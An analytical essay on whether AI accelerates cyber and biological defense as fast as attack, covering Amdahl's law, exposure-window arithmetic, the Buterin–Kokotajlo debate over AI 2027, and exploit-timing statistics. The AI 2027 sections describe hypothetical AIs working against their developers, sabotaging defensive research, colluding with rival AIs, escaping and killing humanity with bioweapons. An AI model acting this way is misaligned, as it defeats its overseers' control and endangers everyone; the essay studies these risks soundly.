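# Whether AI can speed up defense as much as it speeds up attack

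## The stages of a defense and how to measure its race with an attack

Artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up both attack and defense. Attackers use it to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, and defenders use it to find and repair the same flaws. AI may come to have a similar effect on biological weapons and the medicines against them. People disagree about whether defense can keep pace, because an attack on software can run at machine speed, while many defenses have to go through laboratories, purchasing departments and factories before they protect anyone.

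Faster design helps a browser update a great deal and a vaccine much less, which puts them near opposite ends of the range. Once a browser's maker has corrected a flaw, browsers download the new version from its servers and users restart the program. A new vaccine, even if a computer designed it in an afternoon, still has to be tested in people, manufactured and shipped to clinics, and people have to be willing to take it. The dispute intensified in 2025, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress that ends in one version with everyone dead. He asked in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) what would happen if both sides had the powerful AI.

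### Stages and classes

A defense begins when somebody finds a weakness, which in software is usually called a vulnerability or flaw. Somebody then designs and tests a remedy. For software this is normally a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. A regulator or manager approves the remedy, a factory or server produces it, and technicians or automatic updaters install it. Finally, people have to adopt it, meaning they use it and leave it switched on. Deployment covers everything from approval onward, including purchase. Some defenses skip a stage (nobody has to manufacture a patch), but few skip all the slow ones.

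An attack has fewer stages than a defense. The attacker finds a weakness, builds a working method of using it (an exploit), chooses targets and carries out the attack, without needing anyone's approval. Testing also takes the attacker less effort, because an exploit is still useful if it fails on half its targets, while defenders have to test a patch carefully because breaking half the machines would be a disaster.

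Whether defenders come out ahead also depends on what counts as a finished defense, as it did in contests *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports, where AI agents attacked and defended computers. The defenders succeeded 23.9% of the time if they had to keep the service running and 15.2% if they had to prevent every intrusion. By either standard, the difference between attackers and defenders was not statistically significant.

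Defenses fall into three classes, according to what has to reach the user:

- A software-only defense arrives as code on ordinary computers, as the browser update does. Installation can be automatic.
- Other software runs on equipment already installed that has a physical job to do, such as the controller of a pump or a telephone exchange. The code may be just as quick to write, but the owner has to find a time to stop the machine, and may want to try the change on a spare one first.
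- A hardware-dependent defense needs goods that somebody must make, deliver or install. Vaccines and drugs belong here along with new equipment.

### Amdahl's law

A simple rule gives the effect of speeding up some stages and leaving the others alone. Let *p* be the share of the total time that the faster stages used to take, and let *s* be the number of times faster they become. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

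1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The factor never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* grows. For example, if AI can help with half the work, the whole job can go at most twice as fast.

The rule is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, who was arguing about whether many processors working in parallel would make computers much faster. Amdahl (1967) attributed 40% of the instructions that computers executed to housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. He concluded that effort spent on the parallel part would be wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much. His paper contains no equations; the formula came later. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the rule to work that people do with AI, treating human thought about unfamiliar problems as the sequential part. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies it to chip design: if a stage takes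 a fifth of the total time, making it 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster.

Suppose a defense takes 100 days, 30 for design and testing and 70 for installation. An attack on the same weakness takes 30 days, 27 for digital work and 3 for a step that isn't digital, such as waiting for an employee to open an email. Both sides start on the same day. Now suppose AI makes the attacker's digital work and the defender's design and testing ten times faster.

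| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 100 days | 3 + 70 = 73 days | 1.4 times faster |
| Attack | 30 days | 2.7 + 3 = 5.7 days | 5.3 times faster |
| Exposure window | 70 days | 67.3 days | 2.7 days shorter |
| Defense time divided by attack time | 3.3 | 12.8 | 3.8 times larger |

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use a weakness and a given system still lacks protection. In the example, it runs from the day the attack is ready to the day the installation is complete. The window shrinks slightly, by 2.7 days, because the defender has saved 27 days and the attacker 24.3, even though the ratio of their two times has nearly quadrupled.

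Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The window is how long a system stays open to attack. The ratio is roughly how many attacks one attacker can complete in a row before the protection is in place, which is three at the old speeds and twelve at the new ones. The extra nine matter a great deal if each attack hits a new victim, but hardly at all if the first does all the possible damage.

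More AI of the same kind would not help this defender much. Even if all digital work took no time, the window would still be 67 days. Halving the installation time, on top of the tenfold speedup, would cut it to 32.3 days. But if the defense installed itself in 2 days, instead of needing a technician's visit and taking 70, the same AI tool, equally available to both sides, would close the window. At the old speeds, this defense would have taken 32 days and finished slightly after the attack. At the new speeds, it would take 5 days and finish before the attack, which takes 5.7.

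Wang points out that, in practice, the stages of making a design, checking it and committing to a physical product overlap. A company can order equipment while it is still testing, and AI may also shorten some of the installation. A more basic objection, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* takes from the computer scientist John Gustafson, is that people can use added capacity to do more jobs in the same time instead of doing one job faster. A team whose every patch waits 70 days for installation could still prepare patches for ten flaws at once, which is a gain if the people who handle them next can take ten at once. Wang describes what happens in chip design when they can't keep up. AI agents produce more variants than engineers and testing tools can examine, and the number of accepted changes falls.

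### How many systems, how many attacks

The length of the window doesn't measure how many machines are vulnerable during it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2000), in his monthly newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, drew the window as a curve of risk over time. While only a few people know of a flaw, the risk may be enormous or nil, depending on who they are. The risk rises when someone announces the flaw and rises steeply when someone publishes an automatic tool for exploiting it. It falls as people install the patch, but never quite reaches zero because some people never install it. On this account, defenders should want to reduce the area under the curve. A patch does little until people install it. In early 2000, thieves stole credit card data through a flaw in Microsoft's web server for which a patch had been available for a year and a half.

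Suppose the hypothetical defense takes 70 days to install on 10,000 machines, and an exploit is ready when installation starts. If installation proceeds at an even pace, total exposure is 350,000 machine-days. If automatic updates reach 90% of the machines on the first day and the rest follow at an even pace, the total is 35,000. Exposure is a tenth as large, even though the last machine is protected on the same day in both cases.

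How much an attacker can exploit those machine-days depends on how easily the attack can be repeated. An attacker who has to study each network by hand will get through only a few of them in 70 days. But the Chinese-linked group Hafnium used software vulnerabilities to break into tens of thousands of machines with almost no deception of individual victims, according to an article in Lawfare. AI that makes it easier to choose targets and carry out attacks therefore adds to the harm even if the first attack comes no sooner.

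Two models from 2026 describe this repetition mathematically. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats open vulnerabilities as a queue. A vulnerability leaves the queue when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In an illustrative case, AI quadruples the rates at which new flaws arrive, defenders patch them and attackers exploit them. The backlog stays the same size, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time, because there are four times as many races with the same odds. When only the arrivals and the attackers speed up, the figure is 13.23. The fourfold rise under equal speedup depends on new flaws also arriving four times as fast, which need not happen if the same AI helps programmers write sounder code.

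*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) holds the rate at which flaws arrive constant and lets attackers attract more attackers to a flaw while it stays open. In its numerical example, a flaw suffers 34 exploits on average before the patch. Doubling the speeds of both sides makes the average infinite. Patching is then fast enough, but attackers multiply faster than defenders discover flaws, so the rare flaw that stays hidden for long draws an enormous number of exploits. This result is weaker than it looks, because the example doubles the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which each one carries out its exploit and leaves. If that rate doubles too, the paper's own formula gives about 6.6 exploits, fewer than at the start. Even with this correction, the slower defensive step, discovery or patching, decides whether the defender keeps up, and AI can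 move the bottleneck from one to the other.

An average time can also mislead, because a defense with a good average can still leave some systems exposed for much longer. Yun and colleagues examined more than 4,400 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects and found that very long delays before a patch were far more common than a simple random process would produce.

### Starting earlier

Defenders can start before attackers do. A defense is in place in time if it takes no longer than the attack plus the defender's head start. In the invented example, a defender who began 67.3 days before the attacker would have no exposure window, despite being almost thirteen times slower. Defenders get a head start when a researcher privately tells a software maker about a flaw, or when an AI company gives them a new model before the public can use it. They can also build protections that do not depend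 on knowing the particular flaw. Schneier argued for alarm systems that detect an intrusion in progress whichever flaw the intruder used, and such a system can be running years before anyone discovers the flaw.

The attacker can also have the head start. An attacker who finds a flaw and keeps it secret may exploit it for months before the defender learns of it.

Defenders can also slow the attacker down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) mentions human approval for risky actions, limits on the speed of data transfers and locks on accounts after suspicious behavior. These measures add time to the part of the attack that AI cannot speed up. In the example, three more days would lengthen the attack from 5.7 to 8.7 days and lower the ratio from 12.8 to 8.4. The paper's model suggests that even small delays are worthwhile, because a slight shift in the relative speed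 of detection and attack offsets an exponential change in the number of attacks.

### The offense-defense balance

Scholars of war have long compared the two sides by effort instead of time. The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them, often expressed as how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defensive spending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this balance changes when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it, so extending it along the whole border much more than doubles its value. Growth on both sides therefore tends to favor attackers at first, because they can find gaps in the defense, and defenders later, as they fill those gaps.

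Garfinkel and Dafoe applied this to zero days, vulnerabilities that an attacker has found and the defender has not. If a system contains *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, at random and independently, the attacker can expect *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* zero days. With ten flaws, that is 1.6 if both sides find two, 2.5 if both find five, 1.6 again at eight, and zero at ten. In this model, AI that multiplies both sides' ability to find flaws would first increase the number of zero days and then reduce it. If AI tools also tend to find the same flaws for both sides, the defender gains sooner. Missile defense is an exception to this pattern. They expect it to favor the attacker more and more as the numbers of missiles and interceptors grow, because interceptors miss and would get in each other's way long before they could fill the sky around a ship.

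This is the best theoretical reason for optimism about defense, but it leaves out the stages that take longest. In the model, a flaw stops counting once the defender finds it, without anyone having to write or install a patch. No new flaws appear, and the contest lasts a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge the single-round limit and guess that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in their defense, because at any level of technology, an attacker who spends something has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing.

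## The dispute over AI 2027: would other people's defenses keep up?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes people who hardly defend themselves because they trust the AI that later attacks them. In its "race" ending, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, keeps using an AI named Agent-4 after the company's researchers find signs that it is working against them. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to most of the government and makes a secret deal with the leading Chinese AI. In 2029 a single AI, Consensus-1, replaces both. It has no rival and commands an economy of robots. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread unnoticed until they have infected almost everyone, and then Consensus-1 triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die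 within hours, and drones kill the rest.

### Buterin's reply

Buterin had argued for defensive technology since well before this scenario appeared. In *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means advancing technologies that protect people faster than those that harm them. He thought people would have to choose such technologies deliberately, because the pursuit of profit alone would not produce them. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), observed that the essay combined ideas usually seen as opposed, such as slowing technology down and speeding it up. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin considered what to do if powerful AI came before the defenses were ready. As a last resort, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. *Vitalik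 Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

*My response to AI 2027*, Buterin's reply of July 2025, applies this idea to one imagined attack. Buterin accepts the scenario's timetable for the sake of argument, although he expects superhuman AI to take longer. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about where it was. Yet in the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even aging by 2029, including in the ending where everybody dies. He argues that a world that can do that ought to be able to protect itself against germs.

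He lists three kinds of protection that people are already developing. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps clean the air in buildings. Sensors detect an infection within hours, or pick up unknown genetic sequences in the environment. The standard PCR test can't find unknown sequences because it copies only those the tester already knows. Treatments could strengthen the immune system against infections in general, and could be easier to make locally than the Covid vaccines.

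He also argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. He concedes that many of his measures look unrealistic on a short timetable in today's world, where much government work still happens on paper, but replies that *AI 2027* does not assume today's world. His argument gives a reason to doubt a scenario in which factories are built at superhuman speed but filters are not installed as fast. It does not give a reason to think that anyone could install the filters by 2030 in a world without such rapid construction.

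Even so, the comparison between factories and filters is less close than it looks. An industry that can make so many solar panels could surely make enough lamps. But Consensus-1 builds mostly on open land and gets permission easily because it has captured governments and the media, whereas anyone installing filters has to get into occupied buildings and persuade one owner after another. In the scenario's 2028, new medicines arrive every week but still move slowly through the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, while special economic zones waive the rules for new factories. A government could also waive the rules for air filters if it thought the filters were needed.

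Buterin names three conditions for his defenses to protect more than a few hobbyists:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, control physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defenses at once.
- Consensus-1 does not dominate public discussion so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

He thinks local control could go either way. Some police forces have a strong national command and others do not, and governments might all come to depend on one contractor, such as Palantir. He is more hopeful about hacking, because he expects software security to favor defenders in the end. To protect public opinion, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that acts in their interests and warns them of manipulation. A Taiwanese app already does this on a small scale by checking messages for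 scams and rumors. Since universal adoption would take too long, he would settle at first for politicians, civil servants and important programmers having such AI.

### The arithmetic of airborne disease

Buterin estimates that cleaner air would reduce transmission 4-fold, early detection 3-fold (because infected people would know to stay at home), and even crude strengthening of the immune system 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these make an 18-fold reduction, near the top of his overall estimate of 10- to 20-fold. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

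Epidemiologists measure spread by the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below. The usual estimate for measles is 12 to 18. An 18-fold reduction brings that down to between 0.7 and 1, so the claim barely holds. A 10-fold reduction, at the bottom of Buterin's range, leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would keep spreading among people with no immunity.

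These figures also assume that everyone has every measure. If a measure reduces transmission *k*-fold where people use it and covers a share *c* of places or people, and if people mix evenly, Amdahl's formula gives the average reduction as 1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*k*). Here *c* replaces the share of work that becomes faster. If half of all spaces have the 4-fold air cleaning, transmission falls only 1.6-fold. Even perfect filters in that half would reduce it only 2-fold. The table applies the formula to all three measures, assuming that each covers the same share and that having one makes a person or place no more likely to have another.

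| Share covered | Cleaner air | Early detection | Stronger immunity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 80% | 2.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.4-fold | 7.3-fold |
| 90% | 3.1-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 11-fold |
| 100% | 4-fold | 3-fold | 1.5-fold | 18-fold |

Half coverage would probably stop an influenza like that of 1918, in which each patient infected roughly two others, but would fall far short of stopping measles. Reaching even the bottom of Buterin's range takes nearly 90% coverage of all three measures. Covering the last tenth, which is often the hardest to reach, raises the total from 11-fold to 18-fold.

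Good planning could improve on these numbers by putting filters where the most infections happen. If half the rooms (in schools, hospitals and trains, say) account for 80% of infections, cleaning the air in those rooms reduces transmission 2.5-fold instead of 1.6-fold. But uneven mixing can also make things worse. If people in protected buildings meet only each other, the disease spreads through the rest of the population as if there were no filters.

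Buterin argues, however, that defenses need not succeed completely. A high chance of an attack even partly failing would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it would have a lot to lose. He admits that his measures do not deal with mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules), but he considers both less suited to a sudden, complete victory.

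### Who controls the defenses

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, the scenario's lead author, Kokotajlo (2025), agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons. He also agreed that a friendly AI of similar ability, working with a technology company, could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough, but he doubted that any such AI would exist. The dispute is therefore about both whether defense can be fast and who controls the AI that provides it. Buterin's lamps and filters address speed, while most of the replies are about control.

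Kokotajlo thinks power will be too concentrated by 2030. He imagines the leading companies buying, absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that wonderful technologies appear but nearly all come from AIs working toward the same hostile goals. This is his answer to the charge of inconsistency about the cure for cancer. He also fears that a friendly AI six months behind the hostile one would lose, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

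Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might transform the economy, replied that six months matters little if an AI takeover and the defense against it both need broad physical infrastructure that takes years to build. If so, even one laboratory producing a trustworthy AI would help a great deal, and merging all the laboratories into a single project would be a mistake.

Whether Davidson is right depends on how much the attacker has to build. Suppose the defender needs 36 months to install all three of Buterin's measures everywhere, working at an even pace, and the attacker starts six months earlier. If the attacker also needs 36 months, the defender has covered five sixths of the world when the attack comes, and the formula gives an 8.3-fold reduction in transmission. If the attacker needs only 12 months, the defender has covered one sixth, and the reduction is 1.4-fold. Without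 the attacker's lead, it would still be only 1.9-fold, so Davidson seems right that the lead is not the main thing. But making a pathogen in a laboratory is a much smaller project than refitting the world's buildings, and a slow rollout of defenses doesn't slow the laboratory down. His argument works better against a takeover by robot armies, because the robots have to be manufactured.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected that AIs would develop the defensive technologies, and that in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If some defense threatened the coalition's plans, the AIs could fail to invent it or could supply a poor version. He added that having more companies might not help, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. He also thought a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any its opponents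 had planned for.

Kokotajlo had raised the same possibility of sabotage, and Davidson proposed a test for it. OpenBrain's employees, who presumably don't want to die, could ask the AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and have human experts write their own list. If a good idea appeared only on the experts' list, that would be evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would actually stop it, and people would never agree that the omissions proved anything. He drew a comparison with OpenAI, saying that outside experts could easily list reforms that would keep the company from gathering too much power, but nobody treats the absence of those reforms as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, thought the comparison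 unfair because a company has far more power over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo then granted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but said he had been picturing leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees.

This exchange narrows the disagreement considerably. Davidson's test requires human experts who can recognize a good defense without the AI's help. That seems feasible for air filters, whose performance anybody can measure with instruments, but much less so for a treatment that only a superintelligence understands. Simple defenses therefore have the advantage that people can check them, which Buterin's transmission figures don't reflect.

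Finnveden thought that if several AIs were hostile, they would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't side with humans and expose the others, since courts can enforce a reward promised by humans but not a deal between AIs plotting to break the law. Finnveden supported offering such rewards but doubted that humans would credibly promise enough or be able to tell which AI was telling the truth about the others.

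Kokotajlo and Buterin also meant different things by success. Kokotajlo agreed that Buterin's three conditions might prevent a sudden, total victory by Consensus-1, and he suspected that real events would be messier than the scenario. But he thought Consensus-1 would still win the war that followed. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still face an army of robots and drones from the American and Chinese economies combined. Finnveden pointed out that local control of physical security was supposed to prevent one AI from commanding such an army. But he was skeptical that police forces could resist a national military, and suggested that a government might buy AI for different military units from different companies.

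Kokotajlo thinks offense generally beats defense with AI, so he puts more weight on international agreements to govern the most advanced AI. Buterin also favors slowing AI down, and both men oppose building a single dominant AI and hoping that it is friendly. They disagree about how much people could reduce the danger by making themselves harder to hurt. Kokotajlo gives the example of murder, which societies deal with mainly by catching murderers because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible.

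### Whether anyone builds the defenses beforehand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a longtime prominent pessimist about AI, had not read Buterin's essay when he commented, but his objection still applies to it. If defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead of harmful AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of delusions that chatbots have encouraged, and why did nobody build it first? He added that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down the laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in fast defenses.

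Nobody in the thread answered him. His objection is hard to dismiss as a description of how people usually behave, and Buterin had partly agreed with it in his 2023 essay, which argued that the market would not supply the right defenses on its own. But the objection does not hold in every case. In 2024 the American standards agency published encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, before anybody had a quantum computer able to break the old kind. Yudkowsky's examples do show that having the technology is not enough. Somebody also has to pay for protection against a disaster that has not happened yet, and using AI to design a better filter does not change who pays for it.

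Viliam, another commenter, suggested that a hostile AI could exploit this reluctance by making disaster preparation look ridiculous and keeping the public busy with other quarrels. It could also sell filters that stop every virus except one. He guessed that fewer than 1% of people would have prepared, which in the arithmetic above is practically the same as none.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also discuss slow deployment, but they reject the idea of superintelligence as people usually describe it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, separates three processes: inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organizations to adopt the products. Each has its own speed limit. Electricity and the internet changed the economy as they spread, well after they were invented,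 and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades in the same way. A new model can therefore be far better than the last one without changing much in a hospital or a water company that year.

If AI's effects arrive slowly, defenders have more time to prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the main answer to catastrophic risks. But the organizations that are slow to adopt new technology are mostly the ones that need protecting, while a small group of attackers can adopt it without anyone's approval. The delays that slow AI's wider effects might therefore give such a group a temporary advantage, even without superintelligence.

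Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject when they and Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher, started a research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They are equally critical of people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat the obstacles as permanent. In medicine, for example, one person predicts that AI will cure nearly all diseases, another replies that clinical trials take years, and the conversation stops there. They would rather ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators could change their procedures. They call resilience the most neglected part of society's defenses against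 AI risks.

Both Buterin and his critics need to answer this position. In Buterin's story, a second powerful AI gets the filters installed, leaving little for institutions to do. In *AI 2027*, institutions fail because an AI manipulates them. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, whether buildings have filters depends much more on ordinary decisions, such as who writes the building code and who pays for the work, than on what an AI does. People could start making those decisions without waiting for superhuman AI.

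Institutions can also be quicker to adopt AI than to protect it. *Load-Bearing*, a paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. If operators install AI to run their equipment before they can protect it, the spread of AI adds things to defend faster than it adds defenses.

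### Later scenarios

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027* in a few pages, and gave Davidson the same challenge. The new scenario would describe the defensive technologies that people could start on today, the moment when events took a different course, and how the hostile AIs then failed to take over even though politicians and executives had come to trust them. Kokotajlo predicted that the attempt would show that nobody could build the AI that protects decision-makers from persuasion until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining whoever tried.

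One reader, shanzson, did write an alternative, inspired partly by Buterin's reply. Shanzson agrees that people underestimate humanity's ability to coordinate and defend itself. But in this version, the turning point is an event that alerts the world to the danger, after which governments regulate superintelligence so heavily that they almost ban it. Restrictions on AI therefore provide much of the protection that Buterin expects from lamps and filters.

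*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), published on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, offers a more detailed alternative. It removes the concentration of power that Kokotajlo's objection relied on. In its scenario, two American competitors are one month behind OpenBrain. The author, named only as Steven, considered this closer to the real situation at the start of 2026. One of the competitors, Elaris Labs, builds an AI that is on humanity's side. Agent-4 escapes and spreads copies of itself around the world, but it and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they settle for a deal that leaves Earth alone and gives them three quarters of the rest of the universe.

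People survive in this version in large part because they have a trustworthy AI close to the frontier, which Davidson had suggested would make a large difference. The evidence is limited because the author assumed that trustworthy AI is somewhat easier to build than in *AI 2027*. The author is more optimistic about this than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo liked the scenario but thought events unfolded a little too fast and too optimistically.

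His colleague's commentary also gives two reasons why a friendly AI might lose to a hostile one of equal ability. First, if attack is easier than defense in even one important field, such as biology, the hostile AI can concentrate there. Second, the hostile AI does not have to ask anyone before acting, while a friendly AI that defers to people on important decisions has to wait for their answer and cannot break the law to save time.

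The team's view of the dates also matters, because longer timelines leave more time to install defenses, as both Buterin and Kokotajlo said. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 said that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year for AI that matches humans generally, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. In early 2026, AI Futures Project still called 2027 a top possibility and thought that many of the same events could happen in 2030 or 2035. It considered the date less important than how quickly AI improved once it could do AI research. A later start helps defenders only if they use the extra years before AI reaches that point. In the new scenario, for example, a treaty between the great powers depends on special computer chips, and the AIs expect that manufacturing enough of them will take nearly a year, even with superhuman AI to design them. In the meantime,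 inspectors rely on cruder checks, which work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

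## How much AI has sped up attacks on software

Buterin and Kokotajlo were arguing about attackers who do not exist yet. Security companies have timed and counted ordinary hackers' attacks for years, so it is possible to check whether attacks on software run at machine speed. By late 2026, hackers were exploiting more flaws than a year earlier and reaching some of them sooner. It is much less clear whether the typical attack had become as fast as the headlines suggested.

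### Time to exploit

Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure, or from the release of its patch, to the first known attack that uses the flaw. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimated the mean for 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

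A few very early attacks can produce a mean of minus seven days even if attackers usually strike after the patch. Suppose they exploit nine flaws three days after each patch, and a tenth flaw 97 days before its patch. The mean is then minus seven days, but the median is plus three. An AI that turned every patch into an exploit overnight could bring the mean no lower than about zero. Only attacks on zero days, which come before any patch, can make it negative. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero days. The negative mean therefore reflects attacks on secret flaws more than how quickly anyone writes exploits for public ones.

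Another widely quoted figure, from the security company Flashpoint, is an average of 44 days from a flaw's disclosure, not its patch, to the first observed attack. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *From 745 days to 44* gives the averages for each year from 2020 to 2025: 745, 518, 405, 296, 115 and 44 days. Part of this decline may be an artifact. If Flashpoint groups flaws by year of disclosure, those from 2020 have had five more years to collect late attacks than those from 2025. A flaw disclosed in 2025 and first attacked in 2028 would eventually add about a thousand days to the sum for its year, but it is not in the average yet.

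VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, measures the median time from a flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to its exploitation. Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that this median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's figure is much higher than Flashpoint's partly because VulnCheck includes old flaws that hackers have only now begun to use.

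The most dramatic numbers come from the website Zero Day Clock. Tom's Hardware reported that the site's mean time from disclosure to exploit was just over a day in spring 2026, down from nearly a year in 2021. One version of the site's method counts published demonstration code as an exploit, even if nobody has used it in an attack. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) objects that the site mixes two definitions, relies on catalogue dates that often differ from the real date of disclosure, and starts in 2018, when almost nobody was recording attacks in this way. The site also lists 320 zero days for 2024, while Flashpoint's database lists 89. The blog's author works on that rival database, but the objections about dates and definitions hold regardless.

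| Measured by | Counting starts | Counting stops | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack | Mean of −1 day (2024) | Mean of −7 days (2025) |
| Flashpoint | Disclosure | First observed attack | Average of 115 days (2024) | Average of 44 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | CVE entry | First known attack | Median of 120 days (2025) | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) |
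| Zero Day Clock | CVE entry | Earliest recorded exploit | Mean of nearly a year (2021) | Mean of just over a day (spring 2026) |

Secondary accounts mix up these figures. Claw Times attributes Flashpoint's 44 days to Mandiant. FoxxeLabs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* credits Mandiant with a median of ten hours from disclosure to the first working exploit, but Mandiant's own summary gives a mean of minus seven days. Both also state that attackers exploit 28.3% of disclosed flaws within 24 hours. That cannot be right for flaws in general, because it would mean that about 3,000 flaws disclosed in August 2026 alone were attacked within a day, while Google's researchers counted 141 in eight months. The figure resembles VulnCheck's finding for 2025 that hackers had attacked 28.93% of the *exploited* flaws by the day of their CVE entry. That share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026.

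Verizon, the telecommunications company, publishes an annual study of data breaches. The company announced in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that AI was shrinking the time available for defense from months to "mere hours", but gave no measurement of this. Organizations in the study took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). They had fully fixed 26% of the flaws on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, down from 38%.

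These delays limit how much attackers can still gain by getting faster. Rapid7, another security company, found that the median time for a flaw to reach CISA's list had fallen from 8.5 days to 5. If attacks on a flaw start five days after its disclosure and an organization patches it on day 43, the organization is exposed for 38 days. If AI let attackers start on the day of disclosure, they would gain five more days, fewer than the eleven they gained when defenders' patching time rose from 32 days to 43.

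### Many more flaws, few of them exploited

AI has had a much clearer effect on the discovery of flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the year's flaws (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*).

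That share is small, but the number of exploited flaws is growing. Attackers exploited 127 flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, so the monthly rate rose by two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. The monthly rate quadrupled for flaws that Google rates as high-risk, which attackers can usually exploit reliably and on a wide scale. Attackers exploited 28 of these in all of 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

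Greig (2026) reported in *Google* that Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to flaws that already had a patch. They think hackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements and so build exploits faster. Zero days, or secret flaws, also increased from an average of 8 a month to 11, which would be a substantial part of the rise, about three of the seven additional flaws a month. AI's role in the rest is inferred from timing.

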